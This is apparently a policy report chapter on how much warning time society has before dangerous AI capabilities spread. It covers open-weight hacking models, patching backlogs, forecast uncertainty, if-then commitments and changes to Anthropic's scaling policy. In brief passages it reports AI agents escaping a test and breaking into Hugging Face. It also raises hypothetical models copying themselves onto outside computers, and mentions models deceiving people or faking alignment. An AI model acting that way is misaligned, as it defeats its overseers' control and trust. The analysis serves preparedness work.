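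Suppose terrorists want to use AI to black out a city. Governments can make them less likely to try by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders (*avoidance*). If the terrorists try anyway, the attack may fail because the grid's operators have already used AI to find and repair its weaknesses (*defence*). If the attack succeeds, fewer people die when hospitals have backup power and engineers have practised restarting the grid (*remedy*).

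These measures take very different amounts of time. A cross-border agreement can take years, while a hospital can buy a generator without knowing which weakness attackers will use. The generator also helps in a storm, so the hospital can justify buying it on fairly weak evidence about AI.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. The cycle can be very slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

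### Hacking ability in 2026

In 2026, cyber defence became a real-world test of adaptation buffers. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model.

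*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the improvements in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as some of the largest AISI has seen in its tests of hacking ability.

The early access helped the partners find more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*), and in October it opened a wider programme for security professionals.

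In the summer, open-weight models, which anyone can download, still seemed far behind the top US models in cyberattack ability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% on a joint British and American assessment in July, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

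| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected defenders access |
| 22 May | Defenders have found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 |
| July | Kimi K3 scores less than half as much as top US models |
| 4 November | Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on three simulated networks |

Defenders therefore had just under seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of open weights at roughly that level or above. Less than four of those months remained when K3 scored poorly in July.

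Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33% for K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3. They also did little to lengthen the time before the capability spreads, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

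### How long the buffer lasts

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag by taking an open model's score, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index of general ability. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the Anthropic model it matched. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for estimating when a particular ability will spread, because the ability had already spread by 3 December.

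Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined score from several hacking tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured time horizons on hacking tasks. The table also includes an average for general ability from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

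| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months |
| Epoch AI, for January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, in July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| AISI, for K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | Hacking | About 5 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research's study | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, in October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

A reasonable estimate of the buffer for hacking is therefore four to seven months. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the buffer has probably shrunk, although AISI's latest results suggest the gap has broadly held since July.

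The true gap could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it didn't try hard to get the best performance out of them. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so two models with the same score might not do equally well against a well-protected company.

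Toner warns that the buffer could also end suddenly if someone finds a way to make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The Lyptus Research study gives some reason to worry, because the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when researchers let it process five times as much text per task. That is almost 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months. If open models benefit as much, an attacker willing to pay for more computing could reach a given level well before the usual lag is over. Defenders can spend more too, but only if they have the money and staff.

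The earlier table put wide availability 32 months after the forecast and ten months after the model's release. This left a margin of five months for the hospitals that need 27 months to decide on new software and install it. If the buffer between release and wide availability were four to seven months instead of ten, the capability would be widely available 26 to 29 months after the forecast, and the hospitals' margin would be between −1 and +2 months.

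### How long defenders needed

Four to seven months is enough time to fix a single flaw. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update. By convention, researchers then wait around 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The whole process takes about two months.

The difficulty in 2026 was the number of flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

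If maintainers had fixed those 75 since the April announcement, they were patching about 50 a month and would need more than two years to fix the remaining 1,282. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many maintainers had received their reports only recently and some patches go unannounced. But they would have to patch more than four times as fast to finish within six months. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

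After developers write a patch, users also need time to install it. In October 2026 security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported, but each website's operator then had to install them. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, although SC Media UK reported no mass attacks. An operator who took a week to install the fix was therefore exposed for at least two days after attacks were known to work.

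The PHP flaws were among many that researchers disclosed that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain why installing patches is slow. A patch can break the system it is meant to protect, so both the developer and the organisation using the software have to test it. Hospitals, utilities and ports often have old systems, little money for security and few specialists, and training more specialists could take years. Ee and Kraprayoon say early access is like a lockdown, which gives people time but doesn't produce a vaccine. They want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that work in a hospital or water plant, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more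 than $40 million on tools to find and fix flaws in hospital systems.

AI-assisted attacks increased before an open model as capable as Mythos 5 was available. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, two months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Defenders can therefore have less time than the lag between closed and open models suggests, because some criminals also get into closed models.

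None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. According to CyberScoop, the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A longer buffer might have made little difference to those victims, who had already had years to take basic precautions. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Anthropic said in April that defending the world's computer systems "might take years". Well-staffed software companies could repair a great deal within the buffer, but organisations that had to replace old systems needed much more time.

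### The case that slow adoption leaves time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect society to have much longer before a capability spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Better methods can appear quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

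Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital wants evidence that a system is reliable before letting it make medical decisions, and regulators may require that evidence. People can therefore discover problems while the system is still doing less important work. Like Toner, they would rather make society more resilient than try to keep AI out of the wrong hands.

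The evidence so far supports part of this argument. Todd's scoring of forecasts showed that AI's abilities have exceeded expectations, but its effects on the wider economy have not. For harms that come from widespread use, such as job losses or bad automated decisions, governments may well have years after a capability first appears.

Slow adoption is much less reassuring for hospitals under attack, because it also delays their defences. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware crews do. Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation of why institutions change slowly gives reason to expect criminals to adopt AI first.

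### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

A developer can use its own model as soon as it exists. Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, warns that a company may secretly use a model for its own projects, perhaps with little monitoring (*Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, 2025). Adoption inside AI companies can also be very fast, as the growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research showed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, so the harm they caused didn't depend on customers adopting them.

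Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a capable AI is dangerous only if people give it power, and that companies can restrict what it may do. That is a good argument for restrictions, but it doesn't show that companies will have them ready in time. Toner explicitly leaves AI takeover out of her argument because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The adaptation buffer adds no lead time for dangers of this kind.

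The other exception is a single malicious user. If *N* people have access to a dangerous capability and each independently has a small chance *p* of attempting an attack in a given year, then:

**chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Suppose each user has a one in ten million chance of attempting an attack. With a thousand trusted users, the chance of an attempt is 0.01%. With a million users it is about 10%, and with 100 million an attempt is almost certain. These numbers are invented, and real attackers are not independent of one another. The danger depends on how many people can get access, regardless of whether the other users are hospitals that take ten years to adopt AI or students who start tomorrow. Keeping a model restricted therefore reduces this danger even when slow adoption doesn't.

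An attempt can still fail, and Adler acknowledges that a would-be bioterrorist may find laboratory materials harder to get than knowledge. In the experiment with novices, mid-2025 models gave participants no clear help in the laboratory, which also supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Society may therefore have more time to prepare for biological attacks than the spread of the models suggests. It could use that time for measures on Toner's list that don't depend on controlling AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases and stockpiling protective equipment.

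## Setting notice against response time and choosing when to act

A safeguard, a law and a government order are all possible responses to the same warning, but they need very different amounts of notice. The table compares them for the illustrative work-year threshold, which is 22 months away if time horizons double every 3.6 months and 43 months away if they double every seven months. Each margin allows five months for the observation and decision delay, with one month to test a model and publish the result and four to decide what to do. The five months are an assumption, and a slow government could easily take longer.

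| Response | Response time | Margin if horizons double every 3.6 months | Margin if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers, like the one to Anthropic in June 2026 | Less than a day | +17 months | +38 months |
| Law as quick as California's SB 53 | 12 months | +5 months | +26 months |
| Safeguard that takes as long as ASL-3 did | 20 months | −3 months | +18 months |
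| Law as slow as the EU's rules for general-purpose models | 63 months | −46 months | −25 months |

The result for the safeguard is the most sensitive to the assumptions. At the faster rate, it would be ready in time if the delay were two months instead of five, or if the threshold were 1.7 times as high. It would also be ready in time if each doubling took just over four months, slightly less than METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. At the slower rate, the safeguard is ready 18 months early if growth stays steady. But if AI-driven research doubled the pace of progress every year, the 43 months would shrink to 22 and the safeguard would again be three months late.

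A law that takes 63 months would come too late at any plausible doubling time. For it to arrive in time, each doubling would have to take almost 11 months, and METR has never found a long-run figure much above seven. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because at the faster rate it would have to be thousands of times higher. Lawmakers would have to finish within 17 months at the faster rate or 38 at the slower one, and the EU took 39 months just to pass the AI Act.

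The order takes almost no time, so it would come too late only if the lead time were shorter than the five-month delay. At the faster rate, that would happen if the danger began at a horizon of about 70 hours instead of 2,000. The more likely problem is that officials lack the legal authority to give it, or that the danger begins inside a company.

### From one date to a range of dates

Forecasts of AI have often been wrong by more than five months, so a five-month margin may be too small. Forecasters can describe their uncertainty by giving a probability for each possible date. A convenient choice is a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time until arrival follows a bell curve. The capability is then as likely to arrive in less than half the median time as to take more than twice the median.

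If the median arrival time is 24 months and the standard deviation of its logarithm, σ, is 0.7, the capability has roughly a two-thirds chance of arriving between 12 and 48 months from now. These numbers are illustrative, but the spread isn't unusually wide. Between January and August 2026, the notice in Kokotajlo's forecasts of an Automated Coder fell from 46 months to 15.

A response is late if the capability arrives before the response is finished:

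**chance of being late = Φ(ln(months until the response is finished / median arrival time) / σ)**

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A 12-month response that starts now has a 16% chance of being late, because ln(12/24)/0.7 is −0.99 and 16% of a bell curve lies below that point. The chance rises to 34% if the response starts in six months, and to 50% if it starts in 12 months, because it would then finish on the median date.

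A planner who can accept only a 10% chance of being late has to finish by the tenth percentile, which is less than ten months away. A 12-month response would miss that date even if it started today. Someone planning around the median would instead see 12 months to spare and might feel free to wait that long before starting.

Two forecasts with the same median can therefore call for different decisions. If σ were 0.35 instead of 0.7, a 12-month response would have only a 2% chance of being late. A forecast with a later median can even carry a higher risk. With a median of 30 months and a σ of 1, the chance is 18%. Officials should ask forecasters for the date by which the capability has a 10% chance of having arrived, as well as for the median.

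Sarma and colleagues recommend that policies on safety and security assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think having no defence against a dangerous capability would be much worse than being too early in building the means to test for it. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than superintelligence in 2027 would allow, but also if it has no fallback if the crucial events come later. For example, a company that moved all its engineers to emergency security work for 2027 would need a way to keep its defences running in 2029.

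### When starting early is worth the cost

Starting sooner lowers the chance of being late, but it has a cost. The money can't go to anything else, and people may design an early response badly because they know less about the danger. A simple rule weighs the two:

**start now if (increase in the chance of being late if you wait) × (harm that a timely response would avoid) > extra cost of starting now**

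For the 12-month response, waiting six months raises the chance of being late by 18 percentage points, so starting now is worthwhile if the harm avoided by responding in time is at least 5.6 times the extra cost. If starting now costs a group of hospitals an extra $10 million, the harm avoided would have to be at least $56 million. That figure is an average that includes the chance that no attack happens. A response that prevents half the damage from an attack with a 20% chance of happening avoids a tenth of the damage on average, so the attack would have to threaten at least $560 million of damage.

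The table applies the rule to responses of different lengths, using the same distribution.

| Response time | Chance of being late if it starts now | If it starts in six months | Harm avoided that justifies starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1% | 8% | 13 times the extra cost |
| 12 months | 16% | 34% | 5.6 times |
| 24 months | 50% | 63% | 8 times |
| 63 months | 92% | 93% | 55 times |

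Delay most harms responses that take about a year, because they would finish around when the capability is most likely to arrive. A three-month response can usually wait. The 63-month law will probably take effect after the crossing no matter when work on it starts, so the crossing is a weak reason to hurry. Lawmakers may still have good reason to start now, because the law could help with later, more dangerous models.

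The rule treats a late response as useless, which is often too pessimistic. Hospitals that finish their response two months late are exposed for two months and protected afterwards. In such cases, the calculation should count only the harm that would happen during the gap.

### The evidence dilemma

So far, only the date of the danger has been treated as uncertain. Often nobody knows whether the danger is real either, so officials must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for proof, a problem known as the evidence dilemma.

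Suppose six more months of testing would settle the question. If the danger turns out not to be real, waiting saves the whole cost of the response. If it is real, waiting makes a 12-month response 18 percentage points more likely to be late. With *p* as the chance that the danger is real, starting now is better if:

**p × 0.18 × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of the response**

At a *p* of 50%, the harm avoided must be at least 5.6 times the cost of responding. That minimum rises to 22 times at 20% and falls to 1.4 times at 80%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap response to a very large danger, but an expensive response to a moderate danger should wait for better evidence.

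This calculation assumes that the tests will give a clear answer, which is the best case for waiting. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic has supported a long laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If waiting six months brought no clearer answer, it would postpone the spending but make the response more likely to be late.

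Acting early can also do harm that is hard to see. According to Sarma and colleagues, people notice a disaster that follows a failure to prepare, but nobody can count the research that a premature rule discouraged. They warn that rules could make open models harder to develop, which would concentrate power in a few companies. They add that people can defend almost any precaution by mentioning an unlikely catastrophe. The rule above gives some protection against this, because anyone applying the rule has to state how likely the catastrophe is and how much of it the measure would prevent.

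Some measures largely avoid the dilemma because they are useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. They distinguish these from strategies that make sense only if advanced AI arrives around a particular date, such as strict safety requirements that assume AI will advance quickly. Officials who adopt such a strategy should state the date it assumes and revisit that date as evidence comes in.

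### Deciding before the warning comes

In the first table, deciding takes four of the five months of delay. A company that has already decided what to do would cut the delay to one month, so at the faster rate the 20-month safeguard would be ready one month early instead of three months late. This is the main advantage of an if-then commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, details one in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It concerns a model that could help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests imagining someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training. The model meets the commitment's condition if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

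The developer must keep determined users from getting this advice and store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about when an AI capability will arrive can still agree on a promise to have safeguards in place when it does. Those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later can expect little more than testing until then. A company that expects the capability in three years can also work backwards from the promise to decide how many security engineers to hire this year.

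Karnofsky expected from the start that voluntary promises would eventually fail under commercial pressure, and he thought regulation would have to replace them. He also thought the promises suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, where people may do better to watch for trouble and react.

### Buffers and warning levels

A company that commits in advance to add a safeguard when a model reaches a dangerous capability saves the time it would have spent deciding, but it still needs time to build the safeguard. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near.

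*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this idea to a hypothetical project in which the US government develops advanced AI itself. Technical staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the level at which the project must pause. They would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. They would also report each time *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew by a set factor.

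Hastings-Woodhouse calls for a significant gap between the reporting and stopping levels but doesn't give its size, which we can calculate with the trigger-level formula. Suppose the project needs five months to observe and decide, and three more to install safeguards it has already prepared. Staff should then report at 21% of the stopping level if the capability doubles every 3.6 months, but can wait until 45% if it doubles every seven months. A fixed gap that is wide enough today will be too narrow if progress speeds up.

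Some warnings are too urgent for a quarterly report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system that has sent urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials since the late 1950s. In its first year, the time such messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Eight hours makes little difference to a safeguard that takes 20 months, but it could matter a great deal if a model were copying itself out of a data centre.

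### Powers and plans prepared in advance

A message that reaches the president within an hour is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing when this might happen, or even how likely it is, a government can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let it shut the computers down.

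Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare for a wide range of crises instead of concentrating on the most likely one. Britain's list of national risks put an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without having symptoms.

In a small pilot, the team took 13 of the 65 government functions it had identified and rated how useful each would be in crises involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. It judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 beforehand. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 functions at once, so one missing function could make the whole response fail. The team did the ratings itself, with at most two raters per function, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. It is still plausible that most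 of these functions need advance preparation, because a government can't write a law, hire engineers and win the trust of AI companies in the middle of an emergency.

Two of the cheapest steps are naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators would help. A government can take both without a forecast. More expensive preparations do depend on forecasts, and Mengesha and colleagues deliberately don't say when a government should start paying for them.

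Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make officials reconsider their plans. One is AI that can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks. If that means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, public models will reach that level in less than six months at the current rate. They would then be about 17 months from completing projects that last a work-year, which is just enough time for a five-month delay and a 12-month response. Another sign is AI automating more than half of AI research, about twice the share of Anthropic's research that the company thought Claude led in August.

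However, Sarma and colleagues don't want such signs to trigger set responses automatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what a crossing means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. On this point they disagree with Karnofsky's original proposal. Leaving the decision open makes it easier to choose well, but it adds back the four months that a commitment would have saved. A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to steps that cause little disruption or are easy to reverse, such as restricting access to a new model, and to leave the decision on more disruptive steps until later.

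### Thresholds that nobody can declare crossed

Commitments of this kind became common in the industry. By December 2025, companies had published 12 frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them defined capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check. Before Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category, it wrote that the exact threshold for them and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present", so no test result could trigger a response.

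Even a company may be unable to tell whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the threshold at the time. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

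Companies also have a reason to resolve doubts in their own favour. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a threshold crossed could have obliged Anthropic to adopt very expensive protections or pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A stricter promise strengthens this incentive. An independent tester with access to the model would have less reason to hesitate, provided the company couldn't choose a more agreeable one.

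### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these company policies, and its history shows what can happen to a commitment as the threshold gets closer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of changes that goes back to the first version.

| Version | Buffer before a threshold | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Sixfold growth in effective compute | Required if safeguards aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency |
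| 2.0, October 2024 | No fixed size, but Anthropic must make the case that a model is far enough away | Still required, with a wider exception for when rivals lack equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | No fixed size | Required only under certain conditions that depend on rivals |

The sixfold buffer meant that a model should be safely below the threshold even if its effective compute grew sixfold. How much time that gave depended on the pace of progress. An example in version 3.4 uses a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes about ten months. If progress became twice as fast, the same buffer would last only about five.

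Anthropic stopped setting a fixed size for the buffer because it couldn't measure it. In October 2024, it disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their tests. Both reasons are understandable, but the safeguards still took time to build, and without a number nobody outside the company could check whether Anthropic was starting on them early enough.

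Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mainly from many people getting round a model's protections, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The explanation is reasonable, but changing a requirement so soon before meeting it makes a company's promises harder to trust.

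The biggest change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, when the company dropped its general commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It had also found that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels of security alone, and that governments had moved slowly.

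Two situations can still require Anthropic to delay development. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This may seldom happen, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the requirement ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation.

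The conditions also depend on a threshold that Anthropic has kept revising. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI made research dramatically faster but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. This makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but it also means that a large contribution from AI isn't enough to require a delay. Anthropic suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements, which would restore a kind of buffer, but version 3.4 doesn't include any such thresholds.

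### Whether the new policy is better

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the earlier versions already had an escape clause. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent a much clearer signal than a report in which the company concludes that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead.

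A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of Anthropic's policy change, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers public goals that a company tries to reach.

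There is some evidence for both approaches. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop the ASL-3 filters, and many companies adopted similar frameworks. By 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after publishing its new public goals, Anthropic had met two of them, though one only required it to launch some security research projects. It also delayed pretraining in November, when it no longer had a general commitment to pause.

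The change matters for calculating a margin, though. Under the old policy, an outsider could assume, perhaps too trustingly, that a crossing would lead to safeguards or a pause. Now Anthropic has to weigh the risks, the benefits and its competitors' behaviour each time, so the calculation should again include the time it takes to decide. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, while horizons currently double every 3.6 months. But once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must report within 30 days.

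### Warnings that nobody acts on

A clear threshold can also have no effect. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes what someone in 2020 might have named as reasons to pause AI development, such as a model that appears to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' goals. Models have since done such things or come close, and the post concludes that companies should now act as if they had promised to pause.

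This exercise helps people notice that they have become used to things that would once have alarmed them. It is weaker as an argument for a pause, because anyone writing the list today knows which events have happened and can choose those. People in 2020 also knew less about which early signs would lead to serious harm. The exercise would be more convincing if it used predictions people wrote down at the time.

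Anthropic had hoped that once a model reached one of its thresholds, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to require the same safeguards. Anthropic reports that this mostly did not happen, partly because it was uncertain whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case.

The incident-reporting rules in the EU, California and New York may get warnings to officials sooner, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the rules rely on an agency that can identify the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. If no agency has the staff and legal power to do this, the government will have to build its response from scratch even if a company reports on time.
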